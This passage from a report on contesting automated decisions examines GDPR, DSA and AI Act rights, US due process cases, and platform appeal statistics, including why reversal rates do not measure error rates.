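It is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision in 2019 and the CJEU's ruling. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute itself.

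### Using the GDPR against a penalty

A student at a European university could start by requesting the personal data her university holds on her. In Nowak (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. A detector's report on a named student's essay probably is too. Under this rule, the paramedic student at Australian Catholic University, who received his own essay without the highlighting, would have had a strong claim to the full report.

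She would find it harder to obtain the logic behind the score. Article 15(1)(h) requires this information "at least" for decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Metikoš (2023) describes a long-running disagreement about whether the requirement extends to other automated decisions. If it does not, a university could avoid explaining its detector by having a lecturer make the final decision, even if the lecturer knew no more about the score than the student did.

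The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A student could argue that her lecturer drew strongly on an 84% score if he failed her because of it alone. The argument would be weaker if he had also questioned her and compared the essay with her earlier work.

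If the argument succeeded, the university would have to describe honestly how Turnitin's detector used the essay, or stop basing decisions on the score. Describing this could be difficult, because Turnitin acknowledges that individual predictions may not always be explainable, but the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse.

A benefit claimant would gain more from the right of access, because the logic behind the decision is often simple. A benefits agency in the EU that averaged annual income, as Robodebt did, would have to tell the claimant that it had done so and which income figure it had used. However, national law can restrict the right of access where necessary and proportionate, and an agency might rely on such a restriction during a fraud investigation.

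An institution normally has a month to answer a disclosure request and can take two more months if the request is complex. A student with ten days to appeal may therefore have to write her appeal before she sees the evidence.

Institutions must also disclose some things without being asked. Article 13 requires them to tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind them when they collect the data. The European Data Protection Board lists this article among the grounds for Uber's fine. In a case about restrictions Meta had placed on a user, a court in Ghent, Belgium, found that Meta had not met this duty either. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that mentioning "automated processing" in a privacy statement is not enough. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* adds that Meta had not explained the logic of its decisions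 or their expected consequences.

### Statements of reasons from platforms

A video creator in the EU can rely on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, instead of the GDPR. Article 17 requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it removes or hides content, cuts off payments or suspends an account for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool to help users understand and perhaps challenge these decisions. The table lists what the statement must contain, with an invented example for a channel that a platform closed as spam.

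| What the statement must contain | What the creator might read |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers | "We have permanently closed your channel in every country." |
| The facts and circumstances, including whether someone reported the content | "You uploaded the same video 40 times under different titles. Our own checks found this." |
| Any use of automation to detect the content or make the decision | "Software found the copies, and an employee closed the channel." |
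| The law or rule, and why the content breaks it | "Our spam policy forbids repeated uploads of one video." |
| How to challenge the decision | "You can appeal here, go to a certified dispute body or sue." |

Under the law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must also identify the person who reported the content, but only where strictly necessary. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed of the existing records that cover a single decision and have contents fixed by law.

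A creator who received the invented statement could answer it by showing that the 40 videos were different. If the statement said only "Spam, deceptive practices and scams", she would have much less to rebut. The statement needs to be only as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so a platform that linked two accounts, as YouTube did with Enderman's, might still argue for keeping its signals secret.

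The article also makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", a form of spam. A platform need not send a statement about such content, so it does not have to help scammers avoid detection. But if software wrongly identifies an honest channel as bulk spam, the platform might also withhold the statement from its creator. The exception would not legally apply, because the videos were genuine, but the creator would have to prove that without having received the reasons.

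### A hidden account on X

The first court case about Article 17, as far as Leerssen (2024) knows in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, involved Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy expert. In October 2023 he reposted an article about criticism of EU plans to combat child abuse material, according to NL Times' *Court rules X must give privacy researcher access to personal data*. The article contained the term "child pornography". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X's automated detection flagged the post, and X then restricted his whole account so that other users could no longer find it normally. X later told him that the post had not broken its rules and that it had lifted the restriction (English text of the ruling, Global Freedom of Expression, 2024).

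X argued that Article 17 did not cover a restriction on an entire account, and that it had in any case notified Mekić three times by January 2024. The Amsterdam District Court rejected the first argument and found that X had violated the article. On 5 July 2024 it awarded Mekić damages, which Leerssen believes were the first under the DSA. The court did not order a new statement because, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, X had by then supplied the information and imposed no further restrictions. Since the explanation came after the restriction had ended, it met the article's requirement late and could not have helped Mekić get the restriction lifted sooner.

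Mekić had also asked for his data under the GDPR. A day before the DSA ruling, the same court ordered X to comply or pay €4,000 a day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. X appealed. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that X had supplied only about 10% of his data and cited possible company secrets. The appeal court ruled for Mekić on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the flag, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026).

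### How good the statements are

Platforms must send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed all 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. They compared these statements with the platforms' own transparency reports, for which the Commission had just introduced a standard format. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, to varying degrees. LinkedIn submitted its statements with almost no delay, while Facebook and Instagram sent none for two days in July before catching up.

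Earlier researchers found some defects that matter more to a penalised user. Platforms often cited a breach of their terms of service without naming the provision, and the database had no explicit way to record some actions on accounts. A creator who lost a channel would need this information.

Some platforms have also given contradictory accounts of their automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but declared no fully automated actions in the database. X likewise reported some automation in one and none in the other. Different definitions could explain part of this. But if users received the same information as the database, some may have wrongly believed that a person had decided their case, and so may not have used their rights against automated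 decisions.

The database cannot show what users received. A platform might send a detailed letter and submit only a generic category to the Commission, or the reverse. To find out whether the statements help people, researchers would need a sample of the letters, the content they refer to and the result of any appeal.

### The role of a high-risk AI system

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the decision's main elements, even if a human also took part in the decision. This right applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision seriously affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She must ask the institution that used the system, so a university could not simply send her to the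 vendor.

If a lecturer used a detector's score as one reason among several, the GDPR might not require an explanation of the score, but Article 86 of the AI Act could still apply. The explanation it requires may be limited. "The software flagged your session, and an invigilator watched the video and concluded that you had read from notes" describes the system's role and the main reasons, but not why the software raised the flag. That may be enough to contest the finding, because the student can ask to see the video.

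Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III of the act. One entry covers AI systems intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". Remote proctoring clearly fits. An AI-text detector that checks an essay written at home over two weeks does not fit easily, because the student was not taking a test or being monitored. A detector that checks answers typed during an exam comes closer. Annex III also lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, but a detector estimates who wrote the essay, not how much the student learned. Many students accused based on a detector score may therefore fall outside Article 86.

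Content moderation is not on the list, so a video creator has to rely on the DSA. The list does cover software that public authorities use to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. But the act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a scheme like Robodebt, which used simple averaging, would probably not count as AI. The GDPR, by contrast, covers any fully automated decision, regardless of how the software works.

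According to the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act will not apply until 2 December 2027. They include telling people when such a system is helping to make decisions about them. Without that notice, few people would know to ask for an explanation. It is less clear whether someone could use the Article 86 right to an explanation before that date, because that article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, and other laws can restrict it.

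### Notice and a hearing in the United States

American constitutional law starts from the right to a hearing. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that a person is legally entitled to as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered New York City's procedure for stopping welfare payments. The city gave recipients its reasons and let them reply in writing, but they could not speak to the official who made the decision or question witnesses until after the payments had stopped.

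The Court held that people living on welfare cannot wait that long. Before stopping the payments, the agency must give the recipient notice of its reasons and let her answer in person and confront the witnesses against her. An impartial official must then decide based on the evidence from the hearing and state the reasons. An agency whose only evidence is a score that nobody can explain will find it hard to meet these requirements, because the recipient cannot question a score as she could a witness.

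Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court made the amount of procedure depend on the case. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting an oral hearing. The Court set out the balancing test described earlier, which considers the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken loss (and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it), and the government's interest, including the cost.

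Eldridge lost because eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the medical evidence was mostly in documents, and he could submit more evidence in writing before the decision. He could also have a full hearing afterwards and, if he won, receive the benefits he had missed.

An American agency that used income averaging would do badly on the same test. Its claimants might need the money for food, the rule would often be wrong, and asking for payslips before raising a debt would prevent many errors at modest cost. The result is harder to predict for a learned model with a low error rate, where the objection to the cost of extra checks is stronger.

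### Houston and Loomis

Two cases about secret scores show that it matters greatly what other information the decision-maker considered. Houston's public school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district did not routinely fix known errors, because correcting one teacher's data might also have changed other teachers' scores.

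In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right and so risked losing their jobs by mistake. He did not order SAS to reveal its methods. He reasoned that if a public employer could not make such decisions fairly with a secret algorithm, it should give up the policy, and the company could keep its methods secret. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

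Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from a tool called COMPAS. Loomis objected that the developer would not disclose how the tool weighted his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that he could check the answers and public records behind the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. One of these had to state that the developer keeps the tool's method of calculating the score secret.

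Loomis could therefore correct a wrong fact about himself but not challenge a bad weighting. The warnings help only if judges act on them, and they gave him nothing he could use to contest his score.

Differences between the cases partly explain the two rulings. The Houston district could dismiss a teacher because of the score, while Loomis's judge gave several reasons for the sentence. Smith was also deciding only whether the teachers' claim should go to trial, so he had to view the disputed facts in their favour. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere in the country. Together they suggest that a public body can keep using an opaque score if it can point to other evidence for its decision. That protects people well only if the other evidence would have been enough without the score.

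### Private universities and platforms

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts governments, not private institutions, so a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, which is public, can demand at least some due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a pupil the charge even when he faces only a short suspension. If he denies it, the school must also explain the evidence and let him give his side. Universities have more freedom over academic judgements, because the Court ruled in 1978 that dismissing a student for poor work requires less procedure than punishing misconduct. A student accused of using a chatbot therefore has reason to insist that the charge is misconduct, even if the only penalty is a failed essay.

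Adelphi University is private, so Orion Newby had to rely on the university's own conduct code, and he won largely because the university had not followed it. Another private university could limit what it owes students by promising them less in its code.

In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube does not become part of the government by hosting public debate, so the Constitution does not limit how it moderates videos. American creators mostly have to rely on YouTube's own terms. Congress could require platforms to explain their decisions, as it already requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. Someone turned down for a credit card may therefore learn more about the decision than a creator who loses a channel they relied on for income.

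### Australia's new privacy policies

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and many private organisations must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty, which Parliament created in 2024, covers decisions that use personal information and could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. An organisation has to list the kinds of information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which a person makes the final decision but a program does something "substantially and directly related" to it.

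The policy is a general notice and need not explain any individual result. Under this rule, the department behind Robodebt would have had to disclose that a program used tax records to find overpayments. It could have left out that the program averaged people's income, the one fact that would have exposed the mistake. To learn the reasons for her own debt, a recipient would have had to request them, which Australian administrative law allows in many cases.

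A creator would also learn little from being told that a platform uses software to close accounts. Students' coverage depends on their university. The federal act applies to Australian Catholic University, but most public universities are state bodies and follow state privacy laws. Even a university covered by the act could disclose in its policy that a detector helps to identify misconduct without giving the detector's error rate or telling an accused student what it found in her essay.

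## How appeals work and how often they succeed

A statement of reasons helps a penalised person only if someone will look at her case again. Most of the institutions described so far offered some kind of appeal, but many of those appeals corrected very little. How much an appeal can correct depends largely on choices that the institution or lawmakers make before anyone files one.

### Choices that decide whether an appeal can work

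The reviewer should have no stake in the original decision. Rightsholders who judge Content ID disputes do have a stake, as did the Adelphi officer who rejected an appeal against his own finding. A colleague from another team is more independent, but has the same employer and probably the same targets. An outside body is more independent still, though it may have trouble getting the case file.

The reviewer needs to see the evidence as much as the person appealing does. Without it, the reviewer can only check whether the institution followed its procedure, or take one side's word for what happened.

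If the records are missing, the side with the burden of proof loses the appeal, which is why Robodebt recipients without payslips could end up owing money. An appeal body can instead rule against an institution that does not produce its evidence, which gives the institution a reason to keep its files.

An appeals process also needs a rule on whether the penalty stays in force during the appeal. Suppose a platform suspends 100 accounts, ten of them wrongly, all 100 owners appeal, and each appeal takes 65 days. If the suspensions stay in force, the innocent owners lose a total of 650 days. If the platform pauses the suspensions, the other 90 owners get 5,850 more days to break the rules. Pausing is worthwhile only if a day of wrongful suspension does more than nine times as much harm as a day of continued access for someone who broke the rules. That may be true when a wrongly suspended driver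 loses their income, but it is hardly true when the rule-breakers run a network of scam channels. Deciding appeals in five days would cut the totals to 50 and 450 days, so faster appeals reduce the harm under either rule.

A second appeal can correct the first reviewer's mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of good appeals and the two reviews are independent, only 9% of good appeals fail both times. A second appeal also helps some guilty people. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of bad appeals, almost 10% of them succeed within two attempts. YouTube allows one appeal per termination, so a creator has to make her whole case at once, perhaps before she knows exactly what she is supposed to have done wrong.

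### Two routes under the Digital Services Act

The DSA settles some of these choices for all but the smallest platforms. A user can complain to the platform under Article 20 or go to a certified outside body under Article 21, and can still sue. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also use Articles 20 and 21, which matters for the figures below.

| | Platform's own complaint system (Article 20) | Certified outside body (Article 21) |
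|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Qualified staff must supervise, and software may not decide alone | An independent body that the user chooses |
| Cost to the user | None | None, or a nominal fee |
| Time limit for a decision | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | Normally 90 days |
| The penalty in the meantime | Stays unless the platform lifts it | Stays unless the platform lifts it |
| Effect of a win | The platform must reverse its decision | Not binding, but the platform must engage in good faith |

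Article 20 bans purely automated decisions on complaints, but not on the original penalties. Software can therefore remove a video without breaking the article, but if the creator complains, a person must play some part in the decision. The article does not set a minimum time for that person to spend on the case.

To limit abuse of the complaint system, Article 23 requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently files "manifestly unfounded" (obviously meritless) complaints and, if they continue, to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the circumstances of each case. A spammer who appeals every removal should not be able to delay other people's cases, but a platform that wrongly dismisses a user's complaints could also count them against her.

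### What platforms report

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Those users got a post, an account or some income back without a lawyer, and very few would have gone to court.

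The average hides wide differences between companies. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal analysis of the reports that the largest services filed for the second half of 2025, calculated these shares:

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
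| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| All services that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints, but Google did not disclose the outcomes. Maynard's figures are second-hand, and the one for YouTube needs particular care. According to his notes on the data, Google reports separate figures for ordinary content and advertisements, and he adds them together by default. The YouTube total may therefore include both advertisers contesting rejected adverts and creators contesting lost channels.

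Google's own figures for the previous six months show how much this could matter. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists these outcomes for complaints about YouTube between January and June 2025:

| | Decision upheld | Decision reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, without advertisements | 193,764 | 247,357 | 56% |
| Advertisements on YouTube | 1,093,121 | 619,437 | 36% |
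| Both together | 1,286,885 | 866,794 | 40% |

Most of the reversals in the first row restored a creator's advertising income, so the 56% gives little idea of how often creators succeed when they appeal a removed video or a terminated channel. Google calls these reversals an expected outcome of rules meant to protect users, creators and advertisers, and it encourages creators to appeal if they think its systems made a mistake.

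YouTube's decisions probably did not become four times better between June and December. If Maynard's total is right, the number of complaints more than tripled while the number of reversals fell from about 867,000 to roughly 670,000, so most of the additional complaints failed. Google may have changed what it counts, because a standard format for these reports took effect on 1 July 2025. Advertisers with hopeless cases may also have begun to complain in bulk.

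The figures for unfounded complaints have a similar problem. Maynard reports that YouTube made 1,516,915 suspensions for such complaints in the second half of 2025, and concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports. But in its report for the first half, Google stated that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain, so it had no such suspensions to count. It separately listed 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube. If Google counted the same way in the second half, the 1.5 million are mostly appeals about advertisements, not people who lost the right to appeal.

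### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate is misleading as a measure of a platform's errors, even if every reviewer is perfect, although Maynard calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate". Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 40% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and only 5% of the other 900 do, the platform receives 40 appeals against wrong removals and 45 against correct ones. The reviewer reverses the 40 wrong removals and upholds the other 45, so the reversal rate is 40 out of 85, or 47%, while the error rate is 10%.

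The reversal rate is much higher because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. If e is the error rate, a the share of wronged people who appeal and b the share of the others who do, a perfect reviewer's reversal rate is

ea / [ea + (1 − e)b]

A platform can measure the result of this formula without knowing e, a or b, and very different combinations of the three can produce the same result.

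| 1,000 removals | Wrong removals | Appeals from wronged people | Appeals from others | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Appealing becomes easier | 100 | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| The platform makes twice as many mistakes, and more guilty people appeal | 200 | 80 | 240 | 25% |
| As in the original, but the reviewer misses half the mistakes | 100 | 40 | 45 | 24% |

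In the second row, the platform corrects 20 more mistakes than in the first, but its reversal rate is 18% instead of 47%. In the third, it makes twice as many mistakes as in the first but has about half the reversal rate. In the last, a careless reviewer makes the platform look more accurate. We therefore can't tell from TikTok's 46.2% and YouTube's 9.6% which company makes more mistakes or treats appeals more fairly.

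Google Shopping shows how far these measures can diverge. Google reports that in the first half of 2025 it overturned 71% of the automated actions that EU sellers had appealed, counting only closed appeals. Sellers had appealed fewer than 0.07% of all automated actions, so Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of the total. The two percentages give opposite impressions of how often the software is wrong. The smaller one leaves out every mistake that sellers did not appeal, so it is at best a minimum estimate of the error rate. It may not be even that, because Google may have reversed some correct actions after sellers supplied new information or fixed the listing.

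To measure errors, a platform would have to take a random sample of all its penalties, including those that nobody appealed, and have people check them without knowing the original result. YouTube already samples views in a similar way to estimate how much banned material people see. Reviewers check the videos, and YouTube reports that in the second quarter of 2025 about 14 or 15 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules (excluding spam). It could sample terminated channels in the same way. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A figure based on a random sample of penalties would be much more informative than a reversal rate.

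### Cases before the outside bodies

Few people take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. He suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently.

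The *Transparency Report* of one of these bodies, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, suggests that missing evidence is a third explanation. The report covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform applied its own rules consistently, with reference to human rights. If the content has not arrived after 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without anyone judging the case.

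| Result | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these decisions if defaults are included, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. Maynard's 85.5% probably includes many defaults too. A default decision means the platform sent no usable evidence. That is a failing by the platform, but it doesn't show that the original penalty was wrong.

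The 59% figure mostly reflects requests to remove posts that platforms had left up, rather than appeals against penalties. These requests made up more than 2,100 of the 2,907 reviewed cases, and the centre agreed with 63% of them. In nearly 600 cases, the platform had removed content, and the centre sided with the user in 52% of them. It reviewed fewer than 150 account suspensions and overturned 35% of them.

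This route therefore serves suspended users worst. More than 5,000 of them filed eligible disputes with Appeals Centre Europe. Over 4,600 of those disputes concerned Facebook or Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 cases. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the short description from the user's profile. Some platforms argue that penalties for repeatedly sharing possibly prohibited content fall outside Article 21, which the centre disputes. Because platforms supplied content in so few cases, the 35% may not be typical. A platform that sends content only when its case is strong would lose less often than if the centre could review the content in every case.

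The centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. This works for a ban that followed one threatening post, but would work much less well for a ban based on earlier strikes, a pattern across hundreds of uploads or a supposed link to another account, as in Enderman's case. The centre also does not take cases about copyright, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so the Instagram users who told the Oversight Board that Meta had falsely accused them of posting such material would have to find another body or go to court.

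At first, YouTube sent the centre nothing. According to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025), the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube by August 2025. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. The company also pointed to its own appeals system.

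The privacy concern is reasonable, because a suspended account may contain private material about other people, but it was a reason to agree on safeguards. The two sides have since done so in a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube then began sending content, though it still claims that comments fall outside the DSA. The centre's breakdown by platform lists 227 reviewed decisions about YouTube. All concern content that YouTube had left up, so none involves a removed video or a suspended channel.

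A platform might suspect these bodies of favouring users, because platforms pay for the procedure but users choose the body, and one that usually sided with platforms would attract fewer cases. The centre's record is somewhat reassuring, since it upheld 41% of the decisions it could review and about two-thirds of the suspensions. In one case, it agreed with TikTok that a Dutch user had promoted violence by praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment.

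### What happens after a ruling

Outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases closed in the first half of 2025, according to the Commission's press release on the DSA's first two years. These bodies can only recommend that platforms restore content or accounts, and platforms often do not follow the recommendation, although the press release describes the bodies as "restoring content and accounts".

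The best figures come from User Rights, a certified dispute settlement body in Berlin. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights thought they should in 64.9% of cases. The rate approached 90% at TikTok and was about 13% at Meta. Two of the authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so both organisations have an interest in the system's growth.

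The 64.9% includes cases in which the platform obeyed a ruling against it, but also cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change, and cases in which the platform corrected itself early in the procedure. Eder and colleagues also report how often complainants got what they wanted, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to file. They did so in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

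Much of the success comes from platforms reversing their decisions early. When a case begins, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was over half at one company and about 2% at another. This suggests that many mistakes are easy to correct once someone at the platform reads the user's explanation. Internal appeals may not have missed all of these mistakes, because users can go to an outside body such as User Rights without first complaining to the platform.

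User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed proceedings, but this figure also partly reflects missing evidence. In 66% of the cases where User Rights needed the restricted content from the platform, it decided without full information, almost always for the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it found against the platform in 72.1% of cases. That rate is still high, but it covers only decisions that users chose to dispute, so, like the platforms' own reversal rates, it can't be read as an error rate for all decisions.

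Google reports that outside bodies reversed 12 decisions about YouTube in the first half of 2025 and upheld none. Google implemented none of the rulings, and the median case took 151 days, compared with a normal limit of 90. A creator whose channel YouTube had terminated could have won after five months without getting the channel back. The creator of Chase Car, mentioned earlier, described much the same result.

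Some people get their content or account back. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although he had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules required. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. TikTok also followed a recommendation about a suspended Romanian user whose post the centre had found was not hate speech. The centre takes 65 days on average, a delay that is probably harder on someone who lives on advertising income than on a photographer.

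A ruling that the platform ignores may still help the user in court. If it is well reasoned, she can see from it whether her case is strong, and she could show it to a judge, who can issue a binding order. An unfavourable ruling may save her the cost of a hopeless lawsuit. A default ruling has none of these uses because nobody has assessed the evidence.

### Faults that affect many people

Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, many mistakes would remain. In the worked example, the reviewer corrected 40 wrong removals and never saw the other 60. If the software stays the same, the next 1,000 removals will produce the same result. If the platform instead fixed a fault that caused half the mistakes, it would spare 50 people a wrong removal, including many who would never have appealed. Appeals at the same rate would correct 20 of the remaining 50 mistakes, leaving 30 uncorrected.

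A platform can use its lost appeals to find such faults. If it keeps losing cases about artistic nudes, it can change the threshold or retrain its reviewers. Eder and colleagues argue that this should also save money, because platforms pay for outside disputes and better decisions would mean fewer of them. But so few users take disputes outside the platform that the saving is probably too small to persuade a company that does not already want to improve. An institution may also prefer to settle the cases it is losing and keep the rule, as the Australian government did when tribunals rejected income averaging.

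Ombudsmen are independent officials who investigate complaints about public bodies, and they can examine the rule behind many complaints. They usually charge nothing and can demand documents that a single claimant would never obtain. But they normally make recommendations rather than binding orders, and they depend on what officials tell them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. The Royal Commission later found that the departments responsible had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legality.

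In 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had not given users a proper way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission was concerned that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. A reviewer who sees only the post is likely to miss context that only the user could supply.

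The finding gave Meta a chance to inspect the Commission's file, reply in writing and change its procedures. It is not a ruling that Meta broke the law. If the Commission confirms it, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A fine would not restore anyone's account, but better appeal forms would help later users in the EU.

Groups can also collect cases to reveal a pattern that no single dispute could show, such as weak moderation in one language. Three organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The centre sided with the organisations in 68% of the cases it reviewed. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of which concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters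 had missed or that the platforms had not assessed.

These groups wanted more removals, but an association of creators or drivers could use the same method to expose wrongful penalties. It could compare its members' notices and find, for example, that the software kept flagging one kind of video or one closed bridge. Its members would not be a random sample, so it could show that a fault existed but not how common it was.

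Platforms are also free to ignore a pattern. The centre knows of only a few cases where they followed its rulings for the three groups. It sent examples to the European Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks, and the DSA lists implementing such rulings as one way for a platform to reduce those risks. A regulator would have much more reason to investigate a complaint it received a thousand times than one it received once.

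A court can order a platform to change its systems. Brandstätter (2026), in *TikTok appeals German ruling on recommender system under EU Digital Services Act*, describes a private lawsuit in which a German court ordered TikTok to alter parts of its web-based recommender system and its tools for reporting content. The order would affect users whether or not they had complained. TikTok said in April 2026 that it had appealed.

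## What makes human review effective

Human review is worth little if the reviewer only confirms the software's result. The difference between real and nominal review matters in EU data protection law because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, lists three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. An institution must have made a decision about someone, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for that person or affect them about as seriously. Stopping a benefit clearly meets the last condition. Giving an essay a failing grade probably does if the student loses her degree as a result, but holding back a comment for an hour does not.

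Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, so an institution can break the law even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information.

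A video platform could argue that it cannot provide its service without removing spam automatically. A university would find it harder to argue that it has to let software fail students, since lecturers mark the essays anyway. Consent doesn't help the university much either if students must give it to enrol. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises the decision and contains the safeguards.

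A university may try to avoid these safeguards, as well as the duty to explain a score, by having a lecturer approve each detector result. If he approves every result after a few seconds and the university calls this a review, the student gets neither human judgement nor the right to ask for it, unless a regulator or court investigates what he did.

### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a negative assessment. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

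The CJEU treated the score itself as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not have supplied that logic either, because banks generally don't have it.

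A student accused because of a detector's score can also be left without an explanation if the vendor says the university decides and the lecturer cannot explain the score. To show that staff drew strongly on the score, she could point to how they treated other students. Suppose staff at her university saw 200 essays in a year with scores above 80%. If they failed 195 of the students without interviewing anyone, the score looks like the real decision. If they interviewed all 200 and dropped 90 cases, it looks more like a reason to investigate. The first pattern isn't conclusive, though, because careful reviewers would also confirm nearly every flag if the detector was almost always right.

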